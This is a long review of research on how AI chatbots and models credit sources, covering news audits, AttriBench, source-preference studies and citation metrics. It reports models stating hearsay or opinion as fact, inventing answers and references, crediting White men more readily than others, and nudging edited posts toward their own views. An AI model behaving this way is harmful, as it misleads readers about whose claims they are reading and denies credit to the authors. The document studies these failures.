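A Claude model compressed each version together with unrelated notes (eight notes in all) into at most 25 words or, in a harder condition, 12. A model that was not told which version had been used then judged whether the result stated the claim as fact, stated it with a qualification, or left it out. Three runs of each claim at each limit gave 360 results per format for each model.

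| | Qualification kept, labeled field | Qualification kept, brackets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 109 of 360 (30.3%) | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 15.8 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 202 of 360 (56.1%) | 147 of 360 (40.8%) | 15.3 points |

Even with labels, Haiku dropped the qualification about 70% of the time. In many of these cases it dropped the whole claim, which at least doesn't present hearsay as fact. Of the claims Haiku kept at the 25-word limit, it stated about 20% of the labeled ones as fact, compared with about 57% of the bracketed ones.

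The labeled version was 12 characters longer, so Kwon tested whether length explained the result by adding a neutral sentence, "Filed with the rest", to the bracketed version. The bracketed version was then the longer one, but retention rose by only 0.8 points on Haiku and fell by 10.3 on Sonnet. An automatic scorer that uses no language model showed both changes in the opposite direction, so padding has no clear effect. That makes sense because the extra sentence contains no information about the source and leaves the qualification in brackets, where it is still easy to delete.

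Labels raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet, compared with the same words on separate lines without labels. Full sentences, such as "This came from the patient's adult son", may work too, since Kwon found no clear difference between them and the labeled fields. The two models responded to different features of the wording, and Kwon doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

Labels are easier to check than ordinary prose, because a simple program can detect an empty source field. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon's word list found only 49% of the attributions that human annotators had marked in political news, a limitation it shares with Liu and Ren's phrase lists.

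The format worked worst when sources disagreed. One claim was that a company's Helsinki office owned a client relationship. The sales team agreed, but the account plan listed Berlin, and a single source field has to fit both sources into one phrase. On the seven claims of this kind, labels helped by about 12 points on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet. This is a serious weakness for political disputes such as the TikTok ban, where a useful record needs to keep the speakers on both sides. Separate fields for each source might help, but Kwon hasn't tested them.

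The study has other weaknesses. Kwon wrote the claims, designed the scoring and labeled the 50 results used to check it. Anthropic made both tested models and the models that judged their output. An earlier version with ten claims found a difference of only 3.7 points, which could easily have been chance. Kwon then wrote 50 more claims, knowing that the first ten had shown no clear effect. To rule out a lucky choice of claims, Kwon published a prediction before testing 60 new ones on Haiku, and the difference was 15.6 points. This makes the result much more credible for Haiku under tight limits, but someone else still needs to repeat it with other models and real notes.

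Two papers offer some independent support for the general approach. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores evidence separately from claims. The system outperformed existing ones on two benchmarks, especially on tasks that required tracking sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends storing the source, time, supporting evidence and confidence with every memory.

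### Does agreement make the loss more likely?

This loss would count as asymmetric attribution only if models dropped speakers more often from claims they accept than from equally disputed claims they reject. Neither Hagar and colleagues nor Kwon tested this. Most of the claims in Kwon's study concern invented patients, colleagues and offices, so a model has no prior opinion about them. Models evidently drop qualifications even without agreeing with a claim, but agreement could still make them do so more often.

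Two experiments on related changes differ on whether a model's opinions affect its edits. Belem and colleagues measured whether models believed the scientific claims they were rewriting, and found no meaningful correlation with changes in certainty (about −0.1). In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve social media posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism while preserving the meaning. The edits tended to shift posts toward the opinion the model expressed when asked directly, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. Atheism was an exception, since the models spoke positively about it but shifted posts against it.

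The subject matter may explain the difference, because models may have stronger leanings on abortion than on a typical biology finding. Neither experiment measured whether models kept the speaker's name.

A direct test would use short documents that each contain two opposing claims, equally disputed and ascribed to invented speakers with the same verb. The model would summarize each document, and the experimenter would calculate

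*loss rate for accepted claims − loss rate for rejected claims.*

Every claim in the source is attributed to a speaker, so comparing how often each kind of claim loses its speaker applies the measure of asymmetry to summaries. Omitted claims are again counted separately. If the true loss rates were 30% and 15%, the experimenter would need about 120 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

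The experimenter can't infer the model's stance from the summary. A claim without a speaker reads as endorsed, so every missing speaker would count as evidence of agreement, even if the model dropped the name only to save space. The experimenter could ask the model for its opinion in a separate conversation, but it is better to assign the stance, as in the matched-pair test. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that adding an ideological viewpoint to a model's instructions shifted its edits in predictable directions, so an experimenter could have a model summarize the same document under opposite viewpoints.

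For example, a document might quote a senator who calls TikTok a security threat and a lawyer who calls the ban censorship. If models tend to drop the senator's name when told to favor the ban and the lawyer's name when told to oppose it, then agreeing with a claim makes them more likely to drop its source. If they drop the senator's name equally often under both instructions, the cause is more likely to be the claim's wording or its place in the document.

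## News used without naming the newsroom: the Canadian audit

Chatbots rely heavily on journalists for what they know about current events, so news is a useful subject for testing how often they credit their sources. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about Canadian news, first without web search and then with it, and counted how often the answers mentioned or linked to a newsroom. They didn't record whether an answer accepted or criticized a claim, so the audit measures missing attribution overall but can't show whether it differs between accepted and criticized claims.

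### What the models had learned in training

For the first part, Bridgman and Owen used social media posts from 79 national outlets to find the top two English stories and the top French story of each day from January 2024 to mid-February 2026, 2,267 stories in all. A language model turned each headline into an ordinary question and left out the names of news outlets. One question was about why Rachel Notley stepped down as leader of Alberta's New Democratic Party. The researchers put the questions to eight models (a cheaper "economy" model and a flagship from each of four companies) and collected 18,134 responses.

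Each model has a cutoff, the date after which its developer added no new training text. With web search off, a model could have learned about stories from before its cutoff but not about later ones, so the later stories served as a control. If a model did equally well on both, its answers would probably be guesses based on the wording of the questions. Accuracy fell from 37% before the cutoff to 11% after it for the economy models, and from 48% to 7% for the flagships. The drop appeared in every model, even though the cutoffs ranged from May 2024 to August 2025, so the later stories weren't simply harder. The models had evidently learned about many of the earlier events in training.

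Among responses that showed at least partial knowledge of a story from before the cutoff, 92% gave no source, not even a vague reference to "Canadian media".

However, the test for knowledge was easy to pass. ChatGPT's economy model passed it on 72% of the stories from after its cutoff, which it could not have known about, and most of those answers were wrong. For instance, it reported that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, when the bank had cut them. Claude's economy model attempted answers for only 7% of such stories and declined the rest. Some of the answers about earlier stories that passed the test were therefore probably also invented, and so had no source to name.

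A correct answer doesn't show where the model learned the fact. Bridgman and Owen think Canadian journalism is the most plausible source, because most of the stories were domestic, but they acknowledge that wire services, Wikipedia and other public text could also explain the results. This weakens the claim that a model used a particular newspaper more than the claim that it used journalism, since Wikipedia's articles on current events rely largely on news reports. It also makes the 92% figure less damning, because a model answering from parametric memory usually can't identify which of many similar texts it learned a fact from, and any newspaper it named might be a guess.

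### Why the audit reports both 92% and 82%

The accompanying policy brief, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *AI News Audit*, gives the 92% figure but leads with a lower one, that the models provided no source 82% of the time. The 82% covers all 9,227 responses to stories from before the cutoff, including those in which the model didn't know the answer. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

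| | Responses | Mentioned a source | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Showed knowledge** | 6,830 | 550 | 92% |
| **Showed no knowledge** | 2,400 | 1,110 | 54% |
| **All** | 9,230 | 1,660 | 82% |

The models were nearly six times as likely to mention a source when they couldn't answer, because the 82% figure counts recommendations as attribution. When Claude couldn't answer, it often suggested checking CBC News or The Globe and Mail. In the first part of the audit, models recommended news outlets 6,845 times and named them as the source of a claim only 761 times. Attribution was very uneven, but it varied with whether the model could answer rather than with its stance. The 92% figure better measures how often the models used information without crediting it.

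Grok accounted for 95% of the cases in which a model named an outlet as a source. The credit went mainly to large, free outlets. CBC News received 238 of these mentions, the Toronto Star 10 and the Montreal Gazette one.

### Links without names

In the second part, Bridgman and Owen turned web search on and tested the four economy models on 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. All the articles came out after the models' cutoffs, so the models had to find the details online. Bridgman and Owen asked three questions about each article: one about the general topic, one that mentioned facts from the article, and one that named the outlet. They asked each question with and without "Please cite your sources", which gave 3,360 responses.

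The main results come from the 560 responses to general questions that didn't ask for sources. The table compares these responses with those to questions that named the outlet and asked for sources.

| | Covered the article's distinctive reporting, general question | Linked to a Canadian news site, general question | Linked to a Canadian news site, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, outlet named and sources requested |
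|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 54% | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| **Claude** | 72% | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| **Gemini** | 81% | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| **Grok** | 59% | 45% | 91% | 74% |

On general questions, 52% of responses on average linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named any Canadian source in the text. Gemini linked most often but named a Canadian source in only 2% of responses, while ChatGPT linked least often but named one 54% of the time. Depending on the model, only 1% to 16% of responses named the outlet that had published the article.

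This last range probably makes the models look worse than they were. Several outlets often cover the same story, and a model that used and credited CTV's version would still count as failing to name the Toronto Star. When the researchers tried Claude on its consumer website, Claude credited Toronto Life, which is free to read, with facts that the Star had reported about a cancelled condo project. A reader can still check those facts, but the Star gets no credit for them.

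A link that doesn't name the newsroom mainly helps readers who follow it, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Some of the links the audit counted appeared only in data that the companies' systems return alongside the answer, and whether a user sees them depends on the app.

Not every sentence about the news needs to name a newsroom. A rate cut announced by the Bank of Canada is undisputed, so a link is enough under Wikipedia's guideline. A finding from one newspaper's investigation needs the newspaper's name, because readers have to decide how far to trust its reporting. The audit counts both kinds of claim in the same way, so the right rate of naming is below 100%, but the results don't show how far below.

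### Does a request for sources reveal a default?

When the question named the outlet and included a request for sources, the models named it in 74% to 97% of responses. Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is already technically possible and that the gap between linking and naming "is a design choice".

The 74–97% range is weak evidence for this because the question already named the newsroom. If someone asked about the Toronto Star's recent reporting on condo cancellations, for example, a model could score simply by writing "The Toronto Star reported". The result shows that the models don't avoid naming newsrooms, but not that they can work out which newsroom a fact came from. Adding "Please cite your sources" to the general question is a better test, since only the request changes. Bridgman and Owen report that asking for citations substantially improved all four models, but the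 74–97% range doesn't isolate that effect.

The results for general questions better support their conclusion. ChatGPT named a Canadian source in more than half of its answers without being asked, so an AI search product can name sources by default. A search system also has the page it fetched, and the web address usually identifies the publisher. Companies' products differed widely on the same questions, which suggests that product design matters a great deal.

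### How far to trust the numbers

Two of the tested models also helped carry out the audit. Claude helped with everything from the study design to the writing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 coded the responses. Bridgman and Owen then had a model from Alibaba code everything again. The two models' codes agreed closely on whether and how an answer cited a source, with a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much less on accuracy (0.49). The researchers reviewed only 100 responses by hand. The use of AI is less of a concern for the second part's results on links and names, because a simple program found these by matching text and web addresses.

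It is less certain that the results apply to what people see when they use these products. Bridgman and Owen report no significant differences between the economy models and the flagship models, which they piloted with 407 responses, but their own test for links to Canadian news sites found one (p < 0.001). They also tried a few questions on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. Without search, none of the ten answers named a Canadian outlet as a source. With search, ChatGPT cited Canadian outlets effectively, and Claude cited them better than in any other setup. Users who have search turned on may therefore see Canadian outlets credited more than in the main figures, though this check covered only five articles. All the tests took place over two days in February 2026, and the companies have since released newer models.

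### Naming the wrong newsroom

In an earlier experiment, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify a newsroom without being given its name (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

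The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited a web address that led to an error page. Some tools also linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company.

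These results suggest that AI companies could not have fixed attribution in early 2025 by changing a default. Naming the wrong newspaper is worse for readers than naming none, because their trust in that newspaper may lead them to believe a claim it never made. But the tools were given an unusual task, tracing an excerpt to its source, which is harder than naming the publisher of a page they have just fetched. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar also ran each query only once. The tools they tested are now nearly two years old, and current ones may do much better.

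A larger study used ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it and the BBC led it. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025) and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reproduces the other main findings. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

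The 31% figure can't be compared directly with the Canadian results, because it combines answers that give no source with answers that give a wrong or misleading one. The participating broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work, and their own journalists did the grading.

The journalists also graded whether answers distinguished opinion from fact, which is closer to the question of whose voice a claim appears in. An assistant that stated a commentator's opinion as fact would fail this criterion, as would the TikTok summaries that left out who was speaking. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) has a section on the problem, but the main findings don't include a separate rate for it. Such a rate still wouldn't show whether the assistants were biased toward the opinions they presented as facts.

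### When the name says too little

Naming a source correctly is of little use to readers who don't know who is behind it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots for this problem before the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in Politico on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

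The sites included The Alaska Independent, which belongs to the group American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator, which belongs to the Republican-aligned group One Nation. An answer that begins "According to The Alaska Navigator" would count as attributed under any of the measures so far. But a reader who took the site for a local paper would probably trust the claim more than if the answer had left out the name.

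NewsGuard chose its prompts with these sites in mind, so the 48.2% figure doesn't show how often chatbots cite partisan sites in ordinary election answers. The company also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks published far more often during the period, so this difference isn't good evidence that the chatbots preferred the left.

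### What publishers want and how AI companies respond

Publishers object that AI companies profit from their reporting without sending them readers or building their reputation. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Luis Jiménez of the EBU argues that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences", so news organizations can't earn trust through them. Several large Canadian publishers are suing OpenAI in Ontario, arguing that it trained ChatGPT on their content without permission or payment, paNOW reports. Paywalls gave publishers little protection in the Canadian audit. Models covered the distinctive reporting in 64% of responses about paywalled articles, usually because the same story was free elsewhere, compared with 70% for free articles.

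Publishers and readers sometimes need different things from attribution. A link to a free copy on Yahoo News lets a reader check a claim but earns the original publisher nothing. Payment for training data would help publishers, but readers still wouldn't know where any particular sentence came from.

Of the companies in the Tow Center test, only OpenAI and Microsoft responded, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI told Columbia Journalism Review that it helps users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution" and has worked with partners on citation accuracy. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions about the use of their pages.

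Google gave a more detailed answer when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to regulate attribution in Google's AI search features. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google argued that it already has an incentive to attribute and that a rule might reduce clicks to publishers. The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such sources are hard to identify, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones to comply. Many publishers wanted a stricter rule, with "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard.

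### The UK rule and the gap in Canada

The CMA imposed the rule on June 3, 2026. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach that content. It may consider user experience as well as "design aesthetics and source diversity". The rule doesn't require the publisher's name to appear in the sentence, so a clearly labeled link may be enough.

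The CMA accepted part of Google's objection and removed "significant contribution" from its guidance. The phrase was close to the causal condition in citation faithfulness, which requires a cited document to have influenced the answer. Google was right that this influence is hard to establish, but without the phrase the guidance does less to rule out post-rationalization.

According to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also explain how it selects content for attribution and monitors accuracy, and how publishers can report missing or wrong credit. The CMA decided against a dedicated complaints process because Google's index covers billions of websites. Publishers who remain unhappy can withhold their content from the AI features without losing their place in ordinary search results. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out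 for publishers* that Google plans to offer that control worldwide. The CMA's attribution requirement, however, covers only answers shown to users in the UK.

Google had until December 3, 2026, to comply with most of the rule, and has three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages. The rule also entitles publishers to figures on how often users click through from AI answers. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that, a month before the deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about adding more AI data to its search statistics tool for website owners.

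The UK attribution requirement applies to features within Google Search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not to the separate Gemini assistant. Bridgman and Owen tested Gemini but not AI Overviews, which usually show links to sources. The rule therefore wouldn't directly change the behavior the audit measured, so the audit is a poor baseline for judging whether the rule works.

Canada has no attribution requirement for AI companies. Its Online News Act makes large platforms pay for displaying news, but Owen and Bridgman argue that its definitions don't cover companies that absorb and rewrite the news. A report described by World Press Freedom Canada recommends adding AI companies to the act. Global News reported that when reporters asked Marc Miller, the minister responsible, about this in March 2026, he said the issue was making sure companies act responsibly rather than reopening the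 law.

Owen and Bridgman think a rule on attribution would be easier to achieve than one on payment. They suggest regulators could expect AI systems to name journalistic sources by default in the text of an answer. The rule would need an exception for undisputed facts, such as an interest rate cut announced by the Bank of Canada.

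## Whose names are left out: the AttriBench quotation test

The Canadian audit found that chatbots rarely name newsrooms, but it couldn't show whether they credit some people more readily than others. AttriBench, a benchmark from April 2026, tests this with quotations from authors of different races and genders who are about equally famous. The benchmark doesn't vary whether the model agrees with a quotation, so any gap it finds is unequal credit rather than asymmetric attribution.

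### Matching authors by fame

The quotations come from a collection in which 82% of the authors are White and 64% are men. The White men typically had about three times as many Google hits as the Black women. Models recognize famous authors more often, so fame alone could have made White men look favored.

The AttriBench researchers therefore tried to match each Black woman in the collection with a White man, a White woman and a Black man who had similar numbers of hits and quotations. This produced four groups of 742 authors. A second set, which ignores gender, has 831 authors in each of four groups: White, Black, Asian and Latino. Individual matches could be loose, since the rule allowed typical differences of up to tenfold in hits, but a running correction kept the group averages almost identical.

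The researchers then gave eleven models the quotations with two kinds of prompt. With the direct prompt, the models had to identify the author. With the indirect prompt, they had to summarize the context in which the quotation was written, and mentioning the author was optional. The researchers tried both prompts alone and with retrieved text that included the author's name.

Suppression means leaving out the author in response to the indirect prompt. For a quotation *q*, let *a(q)* be its author, *R(q)* the retrieved text, and *N(q)* the set of authors named in the answer. The benchmark has two measures:

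- *S_omit = P(N(q) is empty | indirect prompt, no retrieved text)*, the share of answers that name nobody when the model has only its parametric memory
- *S_evid = P(a(q) is not in N(q) | indirect prompt, a(q) is in R(q))*, the share of answers that fail to name the right author when the input contains the name

The second measure counts wrong names as well as missing ones.

### Accuracy and suppression

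Even when asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author for only about 25–27% of quotations in the first set and 21–23% in the second. Five other models scored below 10%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored below 2%. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first set. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

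The table shows suppression for seven of the models.

| | S_omit, White men | S_omit, Black women | S_evid, White men | S_evid, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 47.1% | 63.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 25.8% | 40.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| **GLM-5** | 27.6% | 43.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 64.5% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 54.4% | 71.2% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
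| **Llama-4 Maverick** | 29.1% | 42.1% | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 71.1% | 81.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% |

Without retrieved text, the 11 models named nobody for an average of 47% of quotations by White men, 57% of those by White women, 58% of those by Black men and 61% of those by Black women. In the second set, the averages were 48% for White authors, 56% for Black authors, 58% for Latino authors and 61% for Asian authors.

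The published rates suggest that these omissions were not mainly sensible caution about quotations the models didn't recognize. In the first set, GPT-5.1 gave a name in about 87% of its answers to the direct prompt and was right in 27%. With the indirect prompt, it gave a name in 42% and was right in 13%. If each answer named one person, about 31% of the names were right with either prompt. For Kimi-K2.5, about 25% were right with either prompt. If the models had mainly left out names they were unsure of, the names they still gave should have been right more often.

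The gaps in S_omit partly reflect differences in recognition, because the models also recognized White men's quotations more often when asked directly. S_evid largely removes this problem by supplying the name, and the gaps become much smaller. In the first set, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4 Maverick omitted White men's names significantly less often than those of every other group. In the second set, six of the 11 models favored White authors in this way. GPT-5.1 wasn't one of the six, but it failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors and 4.2% of White authors. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, even though the researchers ran GPT-5.1 on only 300 quotations per group in this condition to save money.

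### Is a name always relevant?

The researchers argue that the decision to name a quotation's author in a summary of its context shouldn't depend on the author's race or gender. A summary doesn't have to name the author, and they don't claim that it should.

They also tried a third prompt, which asked for the context "mentioning the author if relevant". When the retrieved text included the author's name, every model named the right author almost every time, for all groups. So the models rarely treated the author as irrelevant once the prompt suggested naming them. A developer could probably remove most of the S_evid gap with a short instruction. The instruction helped much less when the models had to rely on memory, and the gaps between groups remained.

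### Fame and demographic labels

Search hits are an imperfect measure of fame because they include other people with the same name. The researchers compared hit counts with the number of times each name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found correlations of 0.85 in the first set and 0.77 in the second. But a shared name inflates both counts. If shared names were more common among Asian authors, for example, those authors would be less famous than the authors they were matched with, which could lead models to recognize them less often.

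Someone can also be famous without being known for a particular quotation. For 3,188 of the quotations, the researchers searched for the exact words together with the author's name. The searches returned about as many hits on average for Black women as for White men, so White men's quotations probably don't appear online with their names more often than Black women's.

The public database Wikidata supplied race labels for only 2% to 28% of authors, depending on the group, so most labels were ones that two language models agreed on. The researchers checked 200 authors by hand and found two with wrong labels, an error rate too low to explain gaps of 10 points or more.

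These gaps could be mistaken for an effect of stance in any test of asymmetric attribution. Suppose GPT-5.1 criticized only claims by White men, endorsed only claims by Black women, and named authors at the rates in the first two columns of the table. It would attribute 53% of the criticized claims and 36% of the endorsed ones, a 17-point difference unrelated to whether it agreed with the claims. The matched-pair test avoids this problem by comparing each claim with itself.

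### What a misplaced citation hides

Unequal credit is unfair to authors and can also mislead readers about a field. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that citations place a claim within existing research and let others scrutinize it. A writer who cites a famous figure and overlooks the original source therefore credits the wrong person and reveals a limited understanding of the scholarship. Radu and Rocher think this most harms underrepresented researchers, whose work is already cited less than it should be. They conclude that researchers who use a model's text must remain responsible for every claim in it and for crediting the original authors.

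Rawls's veil of ignorance is an example of the second error. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device in 1953, before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and argued that it supports utilitarianism, which judges actions and institutions by how much welfare they produce. Rawls rejected that conclusion. An answer that credits only Rawls also hides that similar starting points led the two men to opposing theories.

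Radu and Rocher's letter presents an argument, not an experiment, but a later audit supports part of it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimate that papers from 2025 in four large archives contain about 147,000 invented references, beyond the ordinary errors common before language models. In arXiv papers, the real researchers credited in the invented references had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable genuine references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

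The real references in the same papers were also skewed toward prominent researchers, so the effect may extend well beyond invented works. But the papers' authors tended to have published much less than their peers, and inexperienced authors might favor famous names even without a model's help. The audit also can't identify the researchers who should have received the credit.

### How a source label changes what a model accepts

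In AttriBench, the name is something a model may add to its answer. A name in the input can also affect which claims the model accepts in the first place. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and asked which answer was right. The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't rely on a particular newspaper's reputation. The researchers calculated

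*source preference = P(answer A | both tables have sources) − P(answer A | neither table has a source).*

For example, suppose a model gave answer A a probability of 50% without sources. If that rose to 65% when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points.

Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Most models slightly favored women over men, the opposite of the gender gap in AttriBench. A model might therefore favor women slightly as sources and still name them less often, though the two studies tested mostly different models.

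All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". This doesn't show that they would trust an attributed claim more than the same claim stated as plain fact, because the label draws attention to the missing source and a bare assertion doesn't. The result therefore doesn't contradict Latour's view that tracing a sentence to its author makes it less of a fact.

Repetition could outweigh the source. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice, all the models preferred it to the government's table. The average shift was 30 points, compared with 34 when two different users supplied the same table and 6 when both users' names appeared above a single table. The models were evidently responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Most also preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table that had one. This is a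 concern for retrieval systems, because many websites may repeat a claim without attribution while only one carries the original attributed version.

The test used multiple-choice questions and tables, so the models' preferences could differ in ordinary prose. The preferences persisted when the researchers let the models say that the question couldn't be answered. Most models still usually answered, without a good basis for doing so.

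Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and several models consistently favored certain outlets. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed. Some preferences were reasonable. Models chose papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research, but 19% of the time for computer vision.

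Other preferences led to worse choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from a disfavored website, the model typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. In the reverse case, it did so only 2% of the time. Hiding the websites' names and addresses weakened the preference, so the labels themselves had an effect. If a research assistant passes over a paper at this stage, it can't credit the paper's authors later, even if it handles citations well.

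### When the author's identity changes the model's stance

Source labels also affect whether a model agrees with an opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rated how far they agreed with each one under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a language model or to a person, either with no nationality or with one, as in "a person from China".

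When the statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to a person from China lowered the average for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by about 6 points. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points could have been due to chance.

The effect extended beyond China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% to zero when the stated author was "a person from the USA". The explanation it generated was that the statement didn't fit the American healthcare system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assign people their government's position and then rate the statement from that position. Their examples are the most extreme cases, so the averages are a better guide to the size of the effect.

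In an ordinary answer, a model might therefore criticize a retrieved opinion because of the name attached to it. This could look like a habit of naming the people it disagrees with. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests checking for this by asking the model the same question twice, once with the source and once without it.

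## Whether a citation supports its sentence: from ALCE to CiteVQA

A reader who follows a citation expects to find the claim in the source. Researchers began measuring how often sources support the claims that cite them before ChatGPT existed, and later studies build on their scoring rules. The scores estimate how much of an answer a reader could check, but they don't measure whether the remaining claims are mainly ones the model treats as true.

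### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets this standard if a typical reader would accept it with "according to this source" in front. Annotators decide whether they understand the sentence before they see the source, so the source can't help them guess what a vague "he" or "it" refers to.

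The test is strict. If the source says only that the New York subway opened in 1904, an answer of "late 1904" fails. Answers with misleading wording or missing context also fail. Many human-written texts don't pass. Of the understandable reference summaries that Rashkin and colleagues sampled from a standard news dataset, only 54% passed.

Annotators must ignore whether the source is trustworthy, and the answer doesn't have to include the words "according to". Suppose a senator writes an opinion piece calling TikTok a weapon, and a chatbot writes "TikTok is a weapon" with a link to the piece. According to the piece, TikTok is a weapon, so the sentence passes even though the chatbot has stated an opinion as fact. If the link led to a news report quoting the senator, the sentence should fail, because the report doesn't make the claim itself.

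### Scoring an answer by hand

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used this standard to define two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

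Suppose a chatbot has four passages about the Suez Canal:

- A: The canal opened in 1869.
- B: Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956.
- C: The container ship Ever Given ran aground and blocked the canal in March 2021.
- D: Salvage crews freed the Ever Given after six days.

It writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | A, B | Yes | A |
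| Egypt nationalized it in 1956. | B | Yes | B |
| In March 2021, the Ever Given blocked it for six days. | C, D | Yes | C, D |
| The blockage cost world trade billions of dollars. | D | No | None |
| The canal is still one of the world's busiest shipping routes. | None | No | None |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Passages C and D both count because the third sentence needs the date from one and the duration from the other. The last sentence is true but lowers recall because it has no citation.

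Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a model can get obvious things wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A missing citation therefore counts against a model as much after a settled fact as after a disputed opinion.

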